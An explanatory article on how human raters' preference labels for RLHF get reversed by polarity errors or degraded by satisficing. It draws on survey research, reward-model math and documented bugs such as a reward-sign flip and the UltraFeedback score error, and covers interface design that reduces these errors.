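# Polarity errors and satisficing in human preference data

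## How a rater's judgment becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of which response is better. The people who compare or score responses are called raters, and a preference label records which of two responses a rater marked as better. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher.

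A polarity error occurs when the opposite of a rater's judgment ends up in the data because something reversed the question, the scale, the sides of the screen or the stored file. Satisficing, a term from survey research, means giving a passable answer instead of making the effort to form and report a judgment. A bad label from either cause looks exactly like a good one in the data, and the reward model learns from it too.

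In 2026, a language model often compares responses in place of people. Each comparison costs less than a cent, while a human label costs a dollar or more. In mathematics and coding, a program can frequently check the answer without any preference label. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) reports that leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, but that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

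### From the screen to the file

Suppose a rater asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A says in one line to boil it for six minutes and then put it in cold water. Response B gives the same advice after a paragraph on the history of breakfast, and adds a useful note about cooking at high altitude. The rater decides that A is better and clicks on it. Software then saves the prompt and both responses, with A labeled "chosen" and B labeled "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred A to B and, as Lambert points out, both responses in a pair can be wrong.

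Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of about 169,000 comparisons released in 2022, came from a screen of this kind. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters from two online job platforms, Mechanical Turk and Upwork, held conversations with a model. At each of the model's turns, they saw two responses and picked one to continue with, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness half of the data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the other half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* response. Training a harmless assistant on that half therefore requires labeling the chosen response as the worse one.

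The simplest format is the forced choice, in which the rater must pick one of two options. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors compare anonymous models and can also choose "tie" or "both are bad".

On a graded scale, raters record which response they prefer and how strongly. On a five-point version, 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. An eight-point version has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one response. Low numbers favor A on these scales, but high numbers mean good quality on an ordinary one-to-five rating, so a rater who switches between the two can easily answer backwards. Most of the information about preference strength never reaches the reward model. Bai and colleagues collected preference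 strengths, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so a slight preference for A and a strong one could produce the same label.

With a slider, the rater can score each response separately. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people in many countries rate up to four responses to an opening prompt by dragging a marker from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that raters would not anchor on it. If A gets 72 and B gets 65, a developer can turn the scores into the label "A over B" but cannot recover the scores from the label. Kirk and colleagues concede that scoring takes more mental effort than choosing and adds some noise to each person's answers. A slider can also run between two options to show how much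 the rater prefers one.

Different rating formats usually produce the same kind of data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompts, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. They do not record whether the rater read the second response or clicked the one they intended.

### Where errors enter

Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four stages: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use these to reach a judgment, and report it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that the same account fits people who label data for AI. The fit is imperfect. Surveys usually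 ask people about themselves, while a rater judges a text on the screen, so retrieval consists largely of reading. Raters also answer the same kind of question repeatedly, often until they choose to stop.

The table applies the four steps to a comparison. Its last row lies outside the survey account, since the rater has finished by then.

| Step | What a careful rater does | How satisficing enters | How a polarity error enters |
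|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Takes in the question and the scale | Skips the instructions | Takes "more harmful" to mean "better", or the reverse |
| Retrieval | Reads both responses and recalls what bears on them | Reads only the opening lines | |
| Judgment | Weighs one response against the other | Goes by length or first impression | |
| Reporting | Turns the judgment into a click | Clicks whatever is nearest | Mixes up the sides or the ends of the scale |
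| Storage | | | Code exchanges "chosen" and "rejected" |

Satisficing can occur at any of the rater's four steps. Polarity errors occur at the first step, when the rater interprets the question, at the last, when the rater selects an answer, and afterwards in the data file. A rater who misreads "more harmful" as "better" may still read both responses closely and weigh them well. In that case, the more accurate the rater's judgment is, the more reliably the label is reversed.

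People don't always answer questions in the orderly way a table suggests. In *Background Papers*, for a seminar on surveys and cognitive science, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues observed that a respondent may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Eckman and colleagues add that people backtrack, for instance when the answer options change their idea of what the question meant. A rater can catch a polarity error this way, by seeing "more harmful" on the buttons and rereading the responses before choosing.

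### From the file to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a response to a given prompt. Raters never supply such numbers when they choose between two responses. Developers therefore need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives every item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability

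p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Writing each strength as p = e^r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ = r_A − r_B.

The quantity Δ is the reward gap. Only the gap matters: adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were.

The reward model is trained to give scores that make the recorded labels probable. For each pair, the code subtracts the score of the "rejected" response from the score of the "chosen" one to get Δ, then computes the loss −log σ(Δ), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher. It then changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The code Lambert gives computes the loss in a single line, and that line reflects which response the rater preferred only through which text is in which column.

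If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5 in the egg example, the gap is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the file labels A as chosen, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the file has the two responses the wrong way round, the gap becomes −1 and the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pushes the gap between the two scores. A label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. These forces balance when about 73% of the labels favor A, so training converts a proportion of votes into a distance between scores. However, it can rarely do this one pair at a time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each response only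 once, so the model has to pool what it learns across pairs with similar features. When a pair has only one label, that label also can't be checked against another for the same pair.

Even if nobody has made a mistake, 27% of labels could favor B. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), the share of raters who pick A is exactly σ(Δ). The model therefore allows for disagreement among raters who all read with care, but has no separate term for raters who did not.

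Developers can check the formula against data. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out comparisons by the reward gap Δ and counted how often the rater had picked the higher-scoring response. For a model trained on helpfulness data alone, the frequencies were very close to 1/(1 + e^−Δ). For one trained on helpful and harmless data together, the predictions were slightly underconfident. These results are good evidence that the scores predict recorded labels, but weaker evidence that they predict what raters thought, since any errors in the labels were in the test data too.

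### What counts as a flip

A flip is a recorded label opposite to the one the same rater would have given after reading carefully and answering as intended. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that are flips. Every polarity error is a flip, but a satisficed answer is a flip only when it is the opposite of the careful one.

A label counts as a flip only if it contradicts the rater's own judgment. Other standards, such as agreement with an expert, would give different counts. Suppose a rater who lives in the mountains reads carefully and prefers response B for its note on altitude, while a professional cook prefers A. The label for B correctly records that rater's judgment. HH-RLHF is a harder case because its raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, so a rater could read carefully, follow the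 instructions and still reward a false link. Such labels are not flips, but they are a defect in the data that better instructions might fix.

Treating every minority label as an error would also misclassify many careful judgments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 27% of perfectly careful raters choose the minority label when the reward gap is 1. For the same reason, low agreement between raters does not translate directly into a flip rate.

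When the standard is the rater's own careful judgment, every estimate of ε has to rely on a proxy, because nobody observes the judgment a hurried rater would have made with more care. Sometimes there may be no such judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a spectrum, from stable preferences that the task captures well, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers with no preference behind them. Labels of the last kind can't be classified as flipped or correct, because careful reading would not have produced a definite choice.

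### Random clicking

The flip rate is easiest to work out when some raters pay no attention at all. Let λ be the random clicking rate, the share of labels that raters choose without regard to the responses, and suppose that the remaining labels are all careful ones. Each pair has two possible labels, so a random click matches the careful answer half the time by luck. The flip rate is therefore

ε = λ × ½ + (1 − λ) × 0 = λ/2.

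With 1,000 labels and λ = 20%, raters choose 200 labels at random. About 100 of these are correct and about 100 are flipped, so ε = 10%. Even if raters chose every label at random, ε would reach only 50%. Polarity errors can raise it further, because a rater who reads the scale backwards every time can flip nearly every label.

This holds even if the clicks aren't random. A rater who always clicks on the left also matches the careful answer half the time, provided that the software places the two responses on random sides. Without random placement, the conversion fails. If the response that careful raters would prefer is on the left in 60% of pairs, always clicking left produces flips in 40% of them, and always clicking right produces flips in 60%.

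Filtering also changes λ. Suppose raters use an eight-point scale and the developers, like Anthropic's, discard the weakest preferences, the two middle positions. Random clicks spread evenly over the scale land there 25% of the time. Careful raters may choose those positions more often, say for 40% of pairs, because many pairs really are close. With 1,000 labels and λ = 10%, the filter keeps 75 of the 100 random clicks and 540 of the 900 careful labels. This raises the share of random clicks from 10% to about 12%, and the flip rate from 5% to about 6%.

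## Polarity errors: judgments recorded backwards

Suppose the rater in the egg example has read both responses and prefers the short one, A. A polarity error can turn the label into B in five ways. The rater may misread the question, taking "which is more harmful?" to mean "which is better?". They may understand the question but misread the scale, choosing 5 for "excellent" when 5 stands for "B is much better". They may confuse the sides, remembering the short response on the right when it was on the left. They may click the wrong option by accident. Finally, they may click correctly, but software reverses the answer afterwards.

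These causes produce different patterns of flips. Suppose 100 raters label 50 pairs each, for a total of 5,000 labels. If one click in 100 is a slip, about 50 flips are scattered through the data. An inverted rater, who reads the scale backwards throughout, also produces about 50 flips, but they all come from one person. Now suppose that raters are asked to choose the more harmful response in half of the pairs, as in HH-RLHF, and a programmer forgets to reverse those choices before training a harmless assistant. About 2,500 labels are then backwards, even though every rater did the job properly.

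Low effort can also cause a polarity error. Someone who doesn't read the labels on a scale is satisficing, and if they have a clear view but record its opposite, their answer is also a polarity error. Customer surveys provide the most direct evidence of satisficing that leads to polarity errors.

### When the scale runs the other way

Survey software often lets researchers reverse the order of the answers for a random half of respondents, to balance out any order effects. In *Did You Misclick?*, Pielot and Callegaro (2024) tested this practice at Google in three studies. In the first, they asked users of a Google survey app how satisfied they were with it. They collected 1,500 answers with "very satisfied" at the top of a vertical list and 1,500 with "very dissatisfied" at the top.

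| Answer | "Very satisfied" on top | "Very dissatisfied" on top |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 60.9% | 51.5% |
| Somewhat satisfied | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Neither | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Somewhat dissatisfied | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The reversed list made "very dissatisfied" ten times as common and cut the share of satisfied users from 90% to 82%.

A rough calculation shows how much of this change misreading could explain. Suppose a share m of respondents treat the reversed list as if it ran in the usual order, so that people who mean "very satisfied" choose "very dissatisfied", and so on down the list. The share choosing "very dissatisfied" should then be

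0.5% + m × (60.9% − 0.5%),

which equals the observed 5.0% if m is about 7.5%. The same m predicts 4.2% for "somewhat dissatisfied", fairly close to the actual 5.0%. But it predicts 56.4% for "very satisfied", well above the actual 51.5%. Misreading therefore accounts for the jump at the bottom of the table, while some milder effect probably moved other people from "very satisfied" to "somewhat satisfied".

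In their second study, Pielot and Callegaro asked respondents to rate an entertainment product. Those who chose the top option then saw a question that named their answer and asked whether they had intended it. When "very satisfied" was on top, 96 of 97 confirmed their choice, compared with only 46 of 93 when "very dissatisfied" was on top. The two groups had chosen opposite answers, so the comparison does not give an error rate for the whole scale. But the results suggest that slips of the hand are rare on a list of this kind, since only one person who chose "very satisfied" reported an accident.

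The error rate among "very dissatisfied" answers, about one half, is also much higher than the rate among all answers. Most people were satisfied, so even a small share of them choosing the wrong end could outnumber the people who were actually dissatisfied. Reversed preference labels are not visible in the totals in this way if software places responses on random sides, because A and B each win about half the time and reversing 7.5% of the labels leaves the totals about the same.

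In the third and much larger study, Pielot and Callegaro asked visitors to the Google Fonts website the reversed question, and again asked whether each answer was intended. Of the 4,595 people who gave a usable reply, 470 (10.2%) said they had chosen the wrong option. Of those, 370 had chosen "very dissatisfied", and by far the most common correction was to "very satisfied". Of the 186 people who left comments when asked for the cause, 76 had expected the positive answer at the top, 55 admitted to not paying enough attention, and a few blamed the similar look of "satisfied" and "dissatisfied".

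Pielot and Callegaro reject the possibility that some people took back their criticism out of embarrassment, because the comments did not suggest it and far more of the "somewhat dissatisfied" should then have changed their answers. A bigger limitation is that every visitor saw the reversed list, so the study can't show how many of the 470 mistakes the usual order would have prevented. The second study suggests it would have prevented most of them.

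Fast answers were more often wrong. Among people who had chosen one of the two "dissatisfied" options, 58 of the 98 who answered in under 3.5 seconds had done so by mistake, against 341 of the 977 who took longer. The slower group made about 85% of the mistakes, so Pielot and Callegaro's counts don't support their conclusion that most unintended answers happen when people respond very fast. Discarding every answer under 3.5 seconds would have removed 58 mistakes along with 40 intended answers, and left 341 mistakes in the data.

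### From customers to paid raters

Applying the 10% figure to preference data would be wrong. These respondents answered a single question about a product, with no chance to get used to the layout. The two ends of the scale looked alike, and many people expected the good end at the top. A rater choosing between two responses placed on random sides has no reason to expect the better one on the left. Pielot and Callegaro also doubt that their results extend to longer questionnaires or to scales with clearly different labels.

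The mechanism is more likely to carry over. People answered according to where they expected an option to be, without checking. Paid raters can acquire such expectations through practice. After 200 comparisons in which a click means "this one is better", a rater may keep clicking that way when the question changes to "which is more harmful?". Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, similarly predict that questionnaire respondents are most likely to overlook a change of direction after a block of questions that all run the same way. If this is right, practice reduces errors while the layout stays fixed but makes them more likely when it changes.

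Some people notice a reversed scale and correct their answers. Pielot and Callegaro cite an eye-tracking study in which respondents looked at a satisfaction scale 5.6 times on average when "very dissatisfied" came first, compared with 3.8 times when it came last. They also cite an experiment in which respondents changed their answers more often on the reversed scale. Letting raters change their answers therefore probably prevents some polarity errors, though it takes a little more time.

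### Questions that are easy to get backwards

Questionnaires often include reversed items, which are worded in the opposite direction from the rest, such as "I feel sad" in a questionnaire on happiness. A respondent who agrees with both "I feel happy" and "I feel sad" may have answered one of them backwards, which survey researchers call misresponse.

Misresponse to reversed items is common. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, found an average rate of about 20% across four experiments and a study of published data. The rate depends heavily on the sample and the method. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), a brief from IEA, which runs international school studies, lists work in which researchers flagged from 1% to 36% of respondents for answering opposite statements too similarly.

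Researchers disagree about what causes contradictory answers. Weijters and colleagues distinguish two sources. A careless respondent guesses what the questionnaire is about and answers every item from their general position, so the mistake happens at comprehension. An acquiescent respondent tends to agree with statements regardless of their content, so the mistake happens at reporting. They add a third bias that occurs at retrieval, when someone asked about being talkative recalls occasions when they talked a lot. This shifts the answers without making them contradict each other.

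Swain and colleagues doubt that carelessness or acquiescence explains their results. In their account, people make more errors when comparing a statement with their beliefs takes more mental steps. A cheerful person can agree with "I am often happy" almost at once. To answer "I am not often sad", they have to take in the negation, compare the statement with what they believe, and work out that "agree" is the cheerful answer. *Misresponse to survey questions* (2018), which reports two studies, one using eye tracking, also concludes that difficulty may matter more than researchers have traditionally assumed.

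A confusingly worded question can lead even a careful rater to record a judgment backwards. When asked "which response is less harmful?", a rater may first spot the more harmful one and then have to remember to click on the other. Asking "which response does not fail to follow the instructions?" adds further steps. Telling raters to concentrate may do little to prevent these errors, and simplifying the question could do more.

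The 20% figure is still not an estimate of ε. When two answers conflict, the researcher can't tell which one is backwards, or whether the person has mixed feelings. Acquiescence also has little effect on a comparison of A with B, because there is no statement to agree with. The reversed-item studies do show that people often answer in the wrong direction when the wording is reversed, even in ordinary questionnaires.

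### Small shifts and full reversals

The order of a scale's options can also shift answers without reversing them. People tend to choose options near the start, either because they take the first acceptable answer or because they start from the first option and adjust too little.

Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, tested the effect of scale direction in a Dutch panel. About 3,000 people answered 15 questions on mindfulness and politics, and most answered them again a month later. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the mean was 0.567 when the high or positive end came first and 0.551 when the low or negative end did. On a seven-point scale, that difference is about a tenth of a point.

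A small difference in means does not by itself rule out full reversals. These averages are close to the midpoint, so reversing some answers around it would barely move them. Consistency over time is a better test. The correlation between people's answers a month apart was 0.57 with the positive end first and 0.56 with the negative end first, and changing the direction between the two surveys did not significantly alter that comparison. If many people had misread one direction, its correlation should have been lower, so this panel probably had no problem as large as the one at Google. Its members answered a series of questions, which may have given them time to learn which way the scale ran.

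A polarity error can turn a strong preference for A into an equally strong one for B. A slight bias toward the start of a graded scale, by contrast, changes which response wins only if the rater was close to a tie.

Survey researchers give conflicting advice on whether to vary the direction of a response scale. Yan, Keusch and He (2018), in *The Impact of Question and Scale Characteristics on Scale Direction Effects*, examined 628 questions from American election surveys and found that direction significantly affected the answers to about a quarter of them. The effects were more common on longer scales and in the first half of the questionnaire. Yan and colleagues recommend varying the direction where possible, so that analysts can measure the effect and correct for it. The later Dutch study recommends keeping to one direction, at least when researchers want to compare averages. Pielot and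 Callegaro also favor a fixed direction for vertical satisfaction scales.

Rotation makes most sense for a survey that estimates a population's average, because small shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In preference data, however, each label goes into training separately, so accepting a small shift is usually better than risking that some raters miss the change and answer backwards.

### Reversals in software

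Software can reverse a correct judgment at any point after the rater clicks, and in the extreme case it reverses every label in a file. Because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), the Bradley–Terry model fits the reversed file exactly as well as the original, with the sign of every score changed. The reward model then gives its highest scores to the responses that raters liked least. Changing the sign of the reward later has the same effect, even if every label is correct.

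OpenAI made a sign error of this second kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a reorganization of the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that normally keeps the model's writing close to what it produced before this training. The resulting model was trained toward negative sentiment but still wrote natural language. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A check for incoherent text would have missed the error, though anyone who read the output could see that something was wrong.

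A partial reversal is harder to see. Argilla, which makes data-labeling tools, found one while preparing to train its own chatbot on UltraFeedback. In this large public dataset, a language model rather than human raters scored responses and wrote critiques of them. Argilla's staff sorted the examples to put the highest-rated "chosen" responses first and noticed that some of these were poor. When they displayed the critiques as well, they found harsh criticism next to a score of 10, the highest possible. They identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

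The scores came from a model, so strictly no person's judgment was reversed, but the same fault in a file of human scores would produce polarity errors. The critiques made the fault discoverable because they were a second record of the same judgment, which a preference label alone does not provide.

Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of four other ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, rather than simply correcting the faulty scores. It reports that the preferred response changed in about 50% of cases. Two reasonable ways of scoring can pick different winners, so this figure includes the effect of the new method as well as the effect of the bug. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) says that correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, which may overstate the effect of the bug.

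### Whether raters notice

Raters might catch some reversals if the interface showed them their recorded choices. Wu tested something close to this with 50 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, displayed side by side. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single response, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to explain why in writing. Four of these ten pages secretly showed the response the participant had *rejected*.

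The raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 raters, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One rater had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", but after the swap praised the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. Researchers had earlier found it by secretly swapping photographs of faces that people had chosen.

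The swaps counted as "missed" cover several kinds of behavior. Wu had language models sort the written reasons by which response they referred to, then checked the results by hand. In 69 cases (34.5% of all swaps), the reason matched the response the rater had originally chosen, perhaps because the rater wrote from memory without reading the page closely. Another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either response, and only 42 (21%) drew on the substituted text. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that raters seldom reported a swap, but weaker evidence that they adopted the opposite judgment. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share missed, from 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 swaps as independent when each rater supplied four.

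The 91% is not a rate of polarity errors. Wu created every reversal after the rater had already chosen, so the experiment measures how often people overlook a reversal and not how often reversals happen. If p is the share of labels that come out backwards and d is the share of those that raters catch, the share left in the data is

p × (1 − d).

With p = 2% and d = 9%, 1,000 labels contain 20 polarity errors, of which raters catch about two. If p is zero, the data contain no polarity errors, however inattentive the raters are. Wu's experiment provides evidence only about d, and only for one page design. Raters rarely have to write reasons in ordinary labeling, and Wu accepts that results may differ on professional platforms, which often keep both responses visible.

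Pielot and Callegaro's respondents readily reported mistakes, and the design of the follow-up question probably explains much of the contrast with Wu's raters. The question included the selected answer and asked whether the respondent had meant it. Someone who liked the product could see that "very dissatisfied" was wrong and click an option saying so. Wu's page gave no letter A or B and showed only one of the two texts, so raters had to recognize the swap from memory of a passage they had just read. The page also asked for reasons for the choice without asking whether it was the one they had made, so raters had to raise the objection unprompted.

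Other differences could also matter. People usually know whether they like a product, but two chatbot responses may seem about equally good and be easy to confuse. No experiment here changes one feature at a time, so the benefit of naming the selected option is still an inference. It is a reasonable one, but nobody has yet tested it on preference labels.

### Designing against reversals

The most direct remedy is to keep the meaning of each position fixed. Developers should still randomize which response appears on each side, but the left button should always choose the response on the left, and a scale should run the same way throughout a project. If a project needs both "more helpful" and "more harmful" judgments, assigning them to different raters means that no rater has to switch between them. If the same raters must make both, putting the second kind in a separate block with a new screen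 color and its own practice questions would make the change hard to overlook.

Clearer wording can also help. A button marked "A is more harmful" is clearer than one marked "A". On graded scales, developers can label every point, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", instead of labeling only the ends or using bare numbers. Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, expected full labeling to reduce misresponse because respondents would not have to work out what the middle points meant. Their experiments showed that a scale's format strongly affects misresponse. Pielot and Callegaro suggest that visually distinct end labels, such as "extremely satisfied" and "not at all satisfied", might prevent the confusion they observed, but they did not test this.

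Questions should require as few mental reversals as possible, which sometimes means asking for the opposite of what training needs. If raters find it easier to spot the more harmful response, developers can ask for that one and have software reverse the answer. The reversal then happens in one line of code, which a programmer can test, instead of thousands of times in raters' heads. However, a mistake in that line affects every label. *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* (Weijters and Baumgartner) still favors using reversed items in questionnaires, with caution, partly because they disrupt answers given without regard to content. That benefit justifies including a few reversed items as checks, but not wording the main question backwards.

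A confirmation step should name the chosen response, keep both texts on the screen and offer an easy way to change the answer. The prompt could read, "You chose A, the shorter response, as more helpful. Is that right?" Asking this after every comparison would be slow, and raters might soon click through without reading. Confirmation makes more sense for the first few comparisons of a session, after any change of question, and for a random sample of later pairs.

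For software, the safest practice is to store the original click with the question, the position of each response and the direction of the scale, and to compute the preference label from these. If someone later finds a reversal in the code, they can rebuild the labels without asking the raters again. Before training, a developer can send a few comparisons with obvious answers through the whole system, from the screen to the final reward, and check that the better response gets the higher score. This would expose a complete reversal like OpenAI's. To find a partial one like UltraFeedback's, someone has to read the examples, starting with those that have the most extreme scores.

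## Satisficing: answers given with too little effort

A label can be poor even when the software records the click correctly, if the rater put little thought into it. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), by the social psychologist Jon Krosnick, is the standard account of such answers in survey research. Krosnick took the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon.

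### Krosnick's theory

A thoughtful answer can take a lot of mental effort, and the person giving it often gains nothing from that effort. Krosnick proposed that some respondents therefore put in less. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps of answering (comprehension, retrieval, judgment and reporting) but do them sloppily. They recall fewer considerations, weigh them hastily and accept the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment and report something that will look like an answer. They may rate every item on a list the same, say "don't know" despite having an opinion, or choose at random.

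Both forms of satisficing become more likely as the question gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. According to *Satisficing*, an early research report on the idea, ability and motivation also interact with the burden of the survey. A bored rater without legal training may guess between two long answers about contract law, while an interested lawyer reads them through. On an easy pair, both raters may answer properly.

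Satisficing probably varies from pair to pair, because difficulty does. Suppose raters click at random on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The random clicking rate λ is then 20% overall, which gives a flip rate of 10%, but the flip rate is 2.5% on the easy pairs and 17.5% on the hard ones, where careful judgment would have been most useful.

### Shortcuts on a comparison screen

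Most of the behavior Krosnick described in opinion surveys has a close counterpart in preference data. Annotators comparing texts can also satisfice by judging on length or asking a chatbot.

| Shortcut | Form | Trace in the data | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | Strong | The choice changes about half the time when a pair appears again | None |
| Always choosing one side | Strong | Nearly all clicks fall on the left, or on the right | Toward one side, which cancels out if software places responses at random |
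| Marking "about the same" | Strong | Ties appear even on pairs with an obvious winner | None, but the preference disappears |
| Giving every response the same score | Strong | The scores barely vary | None, because equal scores produce ties |
| Taking the first acceptable response | Weak | The response read first wins too often, mostly when both are decent | Toward whichever response comes first |
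| Choosing the longer or better formatted response | Weak | Length or formatting predicts the choices | Toward long or neatly formatted responses |
| Asking a chatbot | Either | The choices match a chatbot's | Toward whatever the chatbot prefers |

Shortcuts that end in a tie do the least damage, because a developer who drops the ties wastes some money but adds no flipped labels.

Taking the first acceptable response can flip many labels. A rater might read the left response and click on it if it is acceptable, without looking at the other one. The label is correct when the better response is on the left. When the better response is on the right, which happens half the time, the label is a flip unless the left response is unacceptable. If the left response is acceptable in 80% of those cases, 40% of all the rater's labels are flips. This rater still gets the label right when one response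 is plainly bad, so the labels contain good information about which responses are unacceptable but almost none about which of two acceptable responses is better.

### A rater who goes by length

Length is a harder case because longer responses are often better. A one-line answer to a question about mortgage law has probably left something out. If careful reading would favor the longer response in 700 of 1,000 pairs, a rater who always picks the longer one gets 700 labels right, compared with about 500 for someone who clicks at random.

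Suppose the longer response is better in 700 of 1,000 comparisons. A rater who clicks at random wrongly picks the shorter response about 350 times and the longer one about 150 times. A rater who always picks the longer response makes fewer errors, 300, but they all favor the longer response. In this rater's data, longer responses win 100% of the time instead of 70%, and a reward model trained on it can learn to reward padding.

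Whether such a rater is satisficing depends on how they reached the answer. Someone who reads both mortgage answers and prefers the longer one because it covers an important exception has done the task properly. Someone who glances at both and clicks on the longer one has satisficed, although the label is the same and isn't a flip. The two raters give different labels only on pairs like the egg example, where much of the extra length is about the history of breakfast. A third rater might read both responses closely, find them equally good, and pick the longer one. It would be unfair to call that low effort, but the label is little evidence of what the rater values.

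### Experiments on labeling tasks

Most experiments on low-effort labeling have used social media posts. Eckman and colleagues describe one by Kern and colleagues (2023), in which people labeled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Some were randomly assigned to answer both questions on one screen, and others to answer each on a separate screen. Those with separate screens flagged more tweets, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures.

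Eckman and colleagues connect this to a familiar finding from surveys. When people can tick every option that applies, they often pick the first one or two reasonable options and barely look at the rest. Separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each option. For preference data, this suggests using separate screens to ask which response is more accurate and which is clearer. However, separate screens take more clicks, and yes-or-no questions can encourage people to say yes.

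Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), found that people became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was small but statistically significant. Fatigue may explain this, but people may also have become used to offensive language or changed their idea of what counts as hateful. Eckman and colleagues note that the design could not separate the possible mechanisms. Beck also reports early evidence of a contrast effect, in which the same tweet seemed less hateful after a more hateful one. This can happen even to attentive people, so changes over a session do not directly measure satisficing.

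Another of Beck's experiments better isolates the effect of effort. People checked labels presented as the work of an AI system, and they were less likely to correct a label when reporting an error also required them to enter the right value. Survey respondents similarly learn to answer "no" when a "yes" brings follow-up questions. If labelers had to write a reason only for strong preferences, they would probably report too many weak ones. Requiring the same effort for every answer removes that incentive.

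### Handing the task to a chatbot

A rater can paste both responses into a chatbot and click on whichever one it picks. Researchers have mostly measured a related practice, using chatbots to write free-text answers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so for a summarization task.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) measured suspected chatbot use in a short survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the survey to 250 people and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected chatbot use when someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for each written answer, or admitted to using AI. In the basic version of the survey, this flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical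 Turk (84%). Everyone had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work, so a high approval rate did not rule out suspected chatbot use. Some of the Mechanical Turk answers may not have been independent, because 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses.

Xu and Malkin also included a multiple-choice question to test whether people had understood a paragraph. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If raters do the same, a chatbot-written explanation could accompany a random preference label. However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect the platforms more than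 chatbot use.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of the 51 people in this group may still have used a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Some people seem to have given useless answers instead of using a chatbot. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI reduced the number flagged from four in 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) provides stronger evidence that such measures help. On a summarization task, requests and obstacles such as disabling copy and paste cut estimated chatbot use roughly in half, from about 30%. But when researchers asked workers not to use chatbots, the summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords.

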